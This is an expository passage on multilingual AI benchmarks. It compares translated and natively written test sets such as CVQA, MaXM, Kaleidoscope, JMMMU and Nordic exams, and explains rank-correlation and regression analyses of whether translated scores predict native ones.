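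*MaXM* (Changpinyo, Xue and colleagues, 2022) builds its questions and answers from Crossmodal-3600's captions, with as little human work as possible. A machine translates each native speaker's caption into English. A program then picks possible answers from the English caption, writes a question for each, and drops any question it cannot answer correctly from the caption. Machine translation puts the remaining questions and answers into the target language, and a filter removes every pair whose answer does not appear in the original caption. Native speakers then rewrite awkward questions, discard bad ones, and add other acceptable answers.

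The filter was crude in places. In Romanian, it removed 68% of the questions whose answer was "alb", the masculine form of "white", because the caption had the feminine form. Native speakers checked a sample of the draft questions, and the share they judged correct without changes ranged from 47% in Thai to 67% in Hindi. The English drafts needed no translation, but at 63% correct they did no better than the French and Hindi ones, so the program that writes the questions caused many of the faults. The final set has 2,142 questions in seven languages, about 300 in each.

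MaXM falls between translated and native sets. Its topics come from native speakers' captions, but an English question writer decided what to ask about them, so it is unlikely to include a question that only a Thai speaker would think of.

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 questions about pictures, written by fluent speakers who knew the local culture. About 89% of the writers had lived in the country for more than 16 years. The test set covers 30 countries and 31 languages in 39 combinations, so Spanish in Mexico is separate from Spanish in Spain, and Indonesian is separate from Javanese. Each combination has at least about 200 questions. The writers chose pictures from ten categories, such as food, sports and public figures, and were encouraged to use their own photographs, which could not have been in any model's training data. For each picture they wrote up to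 three multiple-choice questions that could not be answered without it, each with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. They wrote the questions in the local language and translated them into English by hand. Another person from the same country and language checked every entry.

*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues, 2025) uses existing multiple-choice exams, which contributors in 20 countries collected in 18 languages. They include school-leaving exams, driving tests and medical licensing exams. Text-recognition software and language models extracted the questions and pictures, and people checked that each picture belonged to its question. Two people had to approve each exam before it was included. Of the 20,911 questions, 55% need a picture.

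The best model in that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 62.9% of the questions correctly, averaged over languages. It scored 73.5% on the text-only questions and 55.6% on those with pictures. Unreadable answers distorted some scores here too. GPT-4o gave no valid answer to 10.5% of the picture questions, and its accuracy on them rises from 49.8% to 55.2% if those questions are left out. Weak models hardly used the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 36.9% of the picture questions right with the pictures and 33.4% without them, where guessing would give 25%. A small model's score on Kaleidoscope is therefore poor evidence of how well it interprets images.

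### The same local question in two languages

The two questions in each CVQA pair have the same picture, four options and right answer but are worded in different languages, so comparing them changes the language while keeping the native content fixed. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are well out of date, but the same comparison would work for any later model.

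| Model | English questions | Local-language questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 74.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9 | 68.5 | −1.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6 | 35.5 | 14.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0 | 31.9 | 17.1 |
| CLIP | 42.7 | 30.6 | 12.1 |
| mBLIP with BLOOMZ | 39.3 | 32.7 | 6.6 |
| M-CLIP | 38.0 | 33.7 | 4.3 |
| mBLIP with mT0 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 0.4 |

The language of the question made almost no difference for GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o still missed about a quarter of the English questions, so its errors had more to do with local knowledge or visual recognition than with understanding the language. LLaVA had trouble with both the content and the language of the questions. It scored 62.0% on GQA and 49.6% on CVQA's English questions, even though CVQA is multiple choice with four options and GQA is open-ended. Its CVQA score fell another 14 points when the questions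 were in the local languages. The 0.4-point gap in the last row means little, because that model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing in either language.

The pairs also change how one reads a difference between two countries. LLaVA scored 51.2% on the Brazilian questions in Portuguese and 27.6% on the Mongolian questions in Mongolian. With the local-language scores alone, a reader might conclude that LLaVA's Mongolian is 23.5 points worse than its Portuguese. But it scored 60.7% and 40.0% on the English versions of the same questions:

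difference with local-language questions = 51.2 − 27.6 = 23.6 points (23.5 before rounding)

difference with English questions = 60.7 − 40.0 = 20.7 points

Most of the difference between the two countries therefore remains when every question is in English. The Mongolian questions may be harder for anyone, or LLaVA may know less about Mongolia, and the pairs cannot show which. The pairs also understate the effect of the language, since LLaVA's score of 27.6% in Mongolian is almost at chance and could hardly fall further.

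In CVQA the English version is the translation, whereas xGQA was translated from English, so any translation noise in CVQA affects the English score. If a question depends on a local word with no English equivalent, the English version may be vaguer and harder, and the gap between English and local-language scores will look smaller than it should. This could be one reason Gemini did slightly better in the local languages.

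### Are the items equally hard?

Makers of parallel benchmarks object that when each language has different items, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a hard test. Gheorghe and colleagues gave this as a reason for building PaMuk-Bench from translations. The native sets provide good evidence for the objection.

MaXM has the clearest case. Its questions differ from language to language, and these are the scores of two models:

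| Language | PaLI-17B | BLIP-2 with translate-test |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 67.3 | 63.3 |
| Thai | 65.6 | 49.0 |
| Hebrew | 60.0 | 49.2 |
| Romanian | 57.4 | 39.0 |
| English | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Chinese | 46.9 | 28.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 20.1 |

BLIP-2 is an English model, so it answered machine translations of the Hindi questions, and its answers were translated back into Hindi. It still scored 14.6 points higher on the Hindi questions than on the English ones. Its Hindi cannot be better than its English, so either the Hindi questions are easier or their list of accepted answers is more generous. The same difference probably inflates PaLI's Hindi score. The gaps between English and other languages that Geigle and colleagues reported on MaXM also include differences of this kind.

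Kaleidoscope's exams differ even more from language to language. Lithuanian had the highest scores, ahead of English and Spanish, although there is much less Lithuanian text to train on. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the Lithuanian questions come from graduation exams, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. On picture questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 93.4% correctly in sociology and 44.4% in mathematics. A model could therefore appear far better in a language whose exams lean toward sociology than in one whose exams lean toward mathematics. Eight of the 18 languages have questions from only one subject.

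Romero and colleagues warn that comparisons between countries in CVQA may be unfair, because writers in some regions mostly asked simple "what is this" questions, while writers elsewhere asked questions that required deeper cultural knowledge. CVQA also has no set of questions about an English-speaking culture to serve as a baseline.

A native test set in a single language has a similar problem when compared with an English test. For *VLM@school*, Peinl and Tischler (2025) collected 2,038 German questions on school subjects from art to physics, many of which they wrote themselves. Of their 13 models, InternVL3-78B scored highest on MMMU, the English test of college subjects, at 72.2%, but it scored only 38.2% on the German questions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did best on those, at 43.3%. Peinl and Tischler say they cannot tell whether the order changed because of the German, the type of question, or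 some developers' tuning of their models for well-known tests.

### Small samples and scarce writers

Native sets are often small. Kaleidoscope has 2,000 questions in Serbian but 126 in Nepali, and a score of 50% on 126 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points. For a country-language combination in CVQA with 200 questions, the margin is about 7 points. Translating a set of several thousand questions avoids this problem. Small samples matter most for languages with few available writers.

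Finding native speakers to write test sets takes time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues needed 116 days to collect about 10,000 Dutch descriptions through a crowdsourcing site. They paid only $821 but had to throw out the work of 60 participants, some of whom appeared to have pasted in Google Translate output. Test makers who do not check for this can end up with machine translations in a set they believe to be native. For MaRVL, Liu and colleagues found only two to four qualified writers per language, so its 276 Swahili sentences come from a few people whose writing habits may affect the score. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not speak some of the languages natively.

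### Replies to the objection

Defenders of native sets can answer that translation makes items the same without making them equally hard. A question about tailgating can be translated into Dutch, but the Dutch version needs a clumsy description, and few Dutch people know the scene in the picture. A model that learned about the world from Dutch text would be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to its ability to understand Dutch. The content that parallel sets hold constant is usually what is familiar to English speakers. Van Miltenburg and colleagues make a related point about training data. They expect that Dutch users would not accept a system that calls a street organ an unusual vehicle, however good the translation is.

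Many uses of a benchmark also don't require comparing languages. A developer choosing a model for Tamil users can run two models on MaRVL's Tamil items. Both are tested on the same sentences and pictures, so differences in difficulty between languages don't matter. The sample still has to be large enough, since a set of 126 questions will distinguish only models whose accuracy differs widely.

When the comparison between languages matters, test makers can measure how hard the items are for people. Liu and colleagues had two new speakers per language answer 200 items from MaRVL. The speakers agreed with the intended answer 96.0% of the time on average, from 93.0% in Swahili to 98.0% in Tamil. Because the items are easy for people in all five languages, a model that scores 20 points lower in one of them has a weakness in that language, though a gap of 5 points could come from the items. This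 check is harder to apply to Kaleidoscope, because people who take a medical licensing exam are not comparable with people who take a driving test.

Researchers can also correct for some differences in content when they analyze the results. In Kaleidoscope, they could compare two languages on a single subject, such as mathematics, if both have enough questions on it. This would remove the advantage that Lithuanian gets from its sociology questions, but it would not correct for one language's mathematics exam being harder than the other's.

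CVQA's pairs are a more direct remedy, because each local question has an English version. They fairly measure how much a change of language lowers a model's score on a given country's questions, apart from any noise in the English translations. MaRVL's experiment with NLVR2 goes further. People translated items in both directions, so the two kinds of content can be compared in both languages. This took only a few hundred translated sentences each way, but Liu and colleagues did it for Mandarin alone.

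## Do translated scores predict native scores?

Translated and native tests contain different questions, so a model may score differently on each. A translated test can still help a developer choose a model for Swedish users if it ranks the candidates the same way a native test would. Several studies have run the same models on both kinds of test and compared the rankings.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose four models get these scores on a translated and a native Swedish test:

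| Model | Translated test | Native test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 71 |
| B | 74 | 75 |
| C | 62 | 50 |
| D | 41 | 38 |

Four models form six pairs. In one pair, model A scores higher than model B on the translated test but lower on the native one. In each of the other five, the same model scores higher on both tests.

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

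Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A variant called tau-b corrects for ties. Without ties, the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests is (1 + tau) / 2, or 83% here. Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.67 if every model scored 20 points lower on the native test.

A high tau is weaker evidence than it seems, because strong models lead on almost any test. Suppose 29 models fall into four size groups of 7, 8, 7 and 7, and on two tests, models in a larger size class always beat models in a smaller one. The tests then agree on all 315 pairs that cross groups. Even if they agree on only half of the 91 pairs within groups, as expected by chance, tau is 315 / 406, or 0.78.

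### Seven native tests against translated MMLU

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models, grouped by size from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters, on text-only questions in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The translated test was MMLU, an English test of school and professional knowledge, which DeepL had translated into all five languages. The study used about 2,800 questions per language and paired each translated set with one or two native tests in the same language. The same team estimated how individual translation errors affect scores.

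In the table, a question counts as culturally sensitive if answering it requires knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. GPT-5.2 assigned these labels. On a sample of 500 questions, it agreed with the majority of three native-language annotators 90.6% of the time, and most of its mistakes were labeling questions as culturally sensitive when they were not.

| Native test | Content | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Tau-b |
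|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and health licensing exams | 545 | 14% | 0.89 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Exams | 534 | 69% | 0.87 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | A broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 668 | 95% | 0.82 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Exams | 224 | 17% | 0.72 |
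| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 |

At a tau of 0.89, the two tests rank about 22 of the 406 pairs of models in opposite orders, and at 0.51 they do so for about 100. The value for SwedishFacts is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74.

Even with a tau of 0.89, it can be unclear which model is best. The five best models on Skolprov were also the five best on translated MMLU, but only one model was in the top three on both. The small models at the bottom of the list raise tau but don't help anyone choose among the large ones.

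### What a translated score adds

To separate the value of the translated test from general strength, Thellmann and colleagues asked whether translated MMLU helps predict a model's native score once its size and reading ability are known. They call this incremental proxy validity. For reading ability they used Belebele, which exists in all five languages. They fitted two equations to the 29 models for each native test:

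native score = a + b₁ · log(size) + b₂ · Belebele score

native score = a + b₁ · log(size) + b₂ · Belebele score + b₃ · translated MMLU score

R² measures each equation's fit as the share of the variation in native scores that the equation accounts for. The gain in R² from the first equation to the second shows how much translated MMLU adds to the prediction. In effect, the comparison tests whether, of two models that are the same size and read Swedish equally well, the one with the higher translated MMLU score also does better on the native test.

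The raw gain can mislead, because it depends on how much the first equation left unexplained. On Skolprov, the first equation left 0.144 unexplained, and translated MMLU accounted for 0.128 of that, or 89%. The fourth column of the table gives this share for every test.

| Native test | R² without MMLU | Gain with MMLU | Share of the rest explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% | Robust |
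| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% | Null |

The gain is larger on SwedishFacts than on Exam-ET, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Size and reading ability already predict Exam-ET scores almost perfectly, leaving little to explain. On SwedishFacts they leave nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and translated MMLU explains hardly any of it.

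The last column labels each result "robust", "marginal" or "null". A result is "robust" if the gain is statistically significant and the 95% interval for b₃ excludes zero when the researchers resample the 29 models 5,000 times. The effect must also stay positive and significant each time they leave out one of the 17 model families. A "marginal" result is significant on the full set but fails one of the other checks. DanishCitizenTest lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen family, and the Estonian INCLUDE test lost it without Qwen. A "null" result is not significant, and its interval includes zero.

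The two tests may be related even where the result is "null". On SwedishFacts, the interval for b₃ runs from −0.10 to 0.33, which is compatible with no effect or a moderate one. The baseline also contains a translated test, because Belebele's questions are parallel across languages. The figures therefore measure what a second translated test adds to the first, and understate how much translated tests predict together.

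Translated MMLU might predict native scores only because it measures how well a model knows MMLU's subjects, whatever the language. The researchers checked this by adding each model's English MMLU score to both equations. Translated MMLU still significantly improved the predictions for six of the seven native tests. For SwedishFacts the improvement was still not significant (p = 0.092), though the interval for b₃ now lay just above zero. The translated questions therefore measured something about a model's ability in the target language that the English questions did not.

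### Shared content and the case of SwedishFacts

Thellmann and colleagues attribute the differences to content. Translation can't add knowledge that MMLU never tested. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and 125 from a mathematics and physics test. MMLU covers the same subjects, and a question about drug doses tests much the same knowledge in Sweden as in the United States. But MMLU has no equivalent of the questions on Danish society in the citizenship test.

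The share of culturally sensitive questions alone does not predict the results well. NRK-Quiz is 86% culturally sensitive and still robust. The Estonian INCLUDE test is only 17% culturally sensitive and is marginal, perhaps because a score on 224 questions is noisy. Among the six multiple-choice tests, the downward trend with cultural sensitivity is not statistically significant. Differences in content are a plausible explanation, but the evidence comes from only seven tests and depends partly on an after-the-fact judgment about which of them resemble MMLU.

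SwedishFacts looks like the strongest evidence that a translated test can't measure local knowledge, but it differs from the other six in two ways. It is almost entirely about Sweden, and it is the only one where the model has to write its answer instead of choosing an option. A small model that has partly learned a fact may recognize the right name among four options but fail to produce it. A model may also know the answer but phrase it in a way that the scoring rejects. Either problem could change how the models rank, even on questions that require no local knowledge.

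The study could not separate the two explanations because it had neither a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts nor an open-ended test with little local content. DanishCitizenTest gives some support to the content explanation, since it is multiple-choice, its content is nearly as local as that of SwedishFacts, and it has the second-weakest result.

The study used a single translator, and all five languages are European. Another translator could change the ranking. Thellmann and colleagues cite a comparison of human and machine translations of a science test into Finnish, in which whether instruction-tuned models ranked above base models depended on the translation.

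### Global MMLU and MultiLoKo

Two other text-only projects approach the same problem by starting from the questions instead of the model rankings. Global MMLU (Singh et al., 2025) is a version of MMLU in 42 languages with improved translations. Several annotators judged whether each of 2,850 questions requires cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Questions for which more than half of the annotators saw no such need were labeled culturally agnostic, and the remaining 27.8% culturally sensitive. Singh and colleagues found that model rankings change when models are scored only on the culturally sensitive questions.

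The shift seems to be small when the models differ widely in strength. Thellmann and colleagues ranked their 29 models separately on sensitive and agnostic MMLU questions, using equal numbers of each (741 in most languages). Tau-b between the two rankings ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 across all languages, including English. Rankings could still shift more among a few models of similar strength.

Translating a culturally sensitive MMLU question also does not make it local to its new readers. MMLU was written in English, largely from an American perspective, and a question that requires knowledge of American law still requires it in Swedish. High agreement between the two halves of MMLU is therefore weak evidence of how well a model knows Sweden.

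MultiLoKo (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) has local questions, sourced separately for each of 31 languages, along with human and machine translations of questions, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on local and translated questions in the same language. For some combinations of model and language, the two accuracies differ by more than 20 points. A difference that large matters when a translated score is used to estimate how often local users will get a right answer, but it need not affect a ranking if it is about the same for every model. The paper describes these differences but, unlike the regressions, does not control for general model strength.

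### Agreement with human preferences

Researchers could also check a translated test against people's opinions of the models. Wu and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 language models on translated tests with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. They measured agreement with Spearman's rho, another rank correlation. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same data, so the two can't be compared directly.

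In Chinese, rho was 0.47 for MMLU translated with Google Translate, 0.49 for Global MMLU, and 0.68 for CMMLU, which consists of authentic questions from Chinese exams. Wu and colleagues conclude that translating English tests is not enough and that localized tests are crucial.

Their own table gives reason for caution. ARC, a science test also translated into Chinese with Google Translate, reached 0.82, and MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, reached 0.86. Both agreed with the voters better than the native test did. A test's subject and the kind of ability it requires evidently affect agreement at least as much as whether its wording is native or translated. The comparison also rests on one native test in one language. With 30 models, the 95% interval around a rho of 0.68 is roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which includes the values for both translations of MMLU.

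The same study attributes the higher correlations of Global MMLU, which it describes as human-translated, to human translation. Across the five languages, Global MMLU's correlations were 0.004 to 0.028 higher than those of the machine-translated version, a difference far too small to support that conclusion with 30 models.

Evidence from Basque also favors native tests. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with human votes on the models' Basque answers. The average score on Basque tests correlated with the votes at a rho above 0.80, and the correlation was particularly strong for the four tests originally written in Basque. The average score on English tests correlated positively but not significantly, and the average score on Spanish tests did not correlate. However, the votes don't measure the same thing as accuracy on a native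 test, since people also reward style and fluency.

### Tests with images

Three studies have scored the same VLMs on translated and native material. None of them calculated tau, so the values below are new calculations from their published tables. For two of the studies, the same models' English scores serve as a control. If the English test predicts the native ranking as well as the translated one does, translation adds little predictive value.

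| Translated test | Native test | Models | Tau-b, translated and native | Tau-b, English and native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xMMMU | CVQA | 14 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| JMMMU, translated part | JMMMU, Japanese part | 19 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, open models only | The same | 16 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Machine-translated Portuguese captions | Native Portuguese captions | 7 | 0.71 to 1.00 | none |

The first row comes from Centurio (Geigle et al.), which tested 14 models on xMMMU, a multilingual version of the college-level test MMMU, and on CVQA, a set of questions people wrote about their own countries. InternVL 2.5 8B ranked first on the non-English parts of xMMMU and fourth on CVQA, and Pangea's ranks were the reverse. English scores on xMMMU predicted the CVQA ranking about as well as the translated scores did.

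A tau of 0.49 is unlikely to be chance, since two unrelated rankings of 14 models would usually have a tau between −0.39 and 0.39. But it is hard to interpret because the two scores average over different languages and the tests differ in subject and difficulty. Most of the models are also similar in size, from 2 to 13 billion parameters. Without very large or very small models, which both tests would rank similarly, tau would be lower here than in the Nordic and Baltic study even if the tests were equally well matched.

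### A translated and a native half in Japanese

*JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024) allows a comparison of translated and newly written questions in the same language, Japanese. It divides the subjects of MMMU into those that depend on culture and those that don't. For 24 subjects that don't, such as mathematics and biology, GPT-4o translated 720 questions into Japanese. Native speakers with knowledge of the subjects corrected the drafts, converted dollar amounts to yen and replaced the English text in the pictures with Japanese. For the subjects that depend on culture, *JMMMU* has 600 new questions on Japanese art, heritage and history and on world history as Japanese schools teach it.

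Two of the strongest models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both scored 52.1% on the English originals and scored almost the same on the translated questions, at 50.6% and 51.8%. On the native Japanese questions, Claude scored 51.0% and GPT-4o 66.7%, a gap that the translated scores did not predict. Onohara and colleagues conclude that relying only on translated tests risks overestimating a model's multilingual ability.

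For the 16 open models, translated scores predicted the native ranking better than English scores did, with a tau-b of 0.55 against 0.31. Nearly all of this advantage comes from three models: EvoVLM JP and LLaVA CALM2, which were trained on Japanese data, and the multilingual Pangea. Without them, tau-b is 0.63 for translated scores and 0.59 for English scores. The translated questions partly measure whether a model has learned Japanese, which the English questions cannot do. All three models still ranked lower on the translated questions than on the native ones. EvoVLM JP, for example, was second among the open models on the native questions and about seventh on the translated ones.

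The open models' scores are too close together for a precise ranking. On the translated questions they range from 27.6% to 38.5%, where guessing gives 24.6%, and each score has a margin of error of more than 3 points. This noise lowers tau even when two tests measure the same ability. GPT-4o got 40.3% of the translated questions right without seeing the pictures, more than any open model did with them, so the ranking may reflect knowledge of the subjects more than vision.

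### The same photographs with two sets of captions

In *Brazilian Portuguese Image Captioning with Transformers*, Bromonschenkel, Paixão and colleagues (2026) asked seven VLMs for Portuguese descriptions of 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K. They compared the descriptions with two sets of reference captions for the same photographs, one that Google Translate produced from the English captions and one that Brazilians wrote.

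With CIDEr-D, a version of the CIDEr measure of caption similarity, tau between the two rankings was 0.71. With BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of words, the rankings were identical. For nine smaller models that the team trained on the translated captions, tau on CIDEr-D was 0.89. This high agreement fits the explanation by content, since the photographs are the same, though seven models is a very small sample.

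The models' ranking was more stable than the gaps between their scores. On CIDEr-D, the Brazilian model ViTucano 2B led GPT-4o by 36 points with the translated references and by 18 with the native ones. The native captions are slightly longer (13.4 words against 12.1), and GPT-4o wrote more than 20 words on average, so part of GPT-4o's gain may come from caption length.

ViTucano 2B ranked first and GPT-4o fourth on CIDEr-D with both sets of references, but this agreement does not show that either ranking is correct. On CLIP-Score, which compares each caption with the image instead of with references, GPT-4o ranked first and ViTucano 2B fourth.
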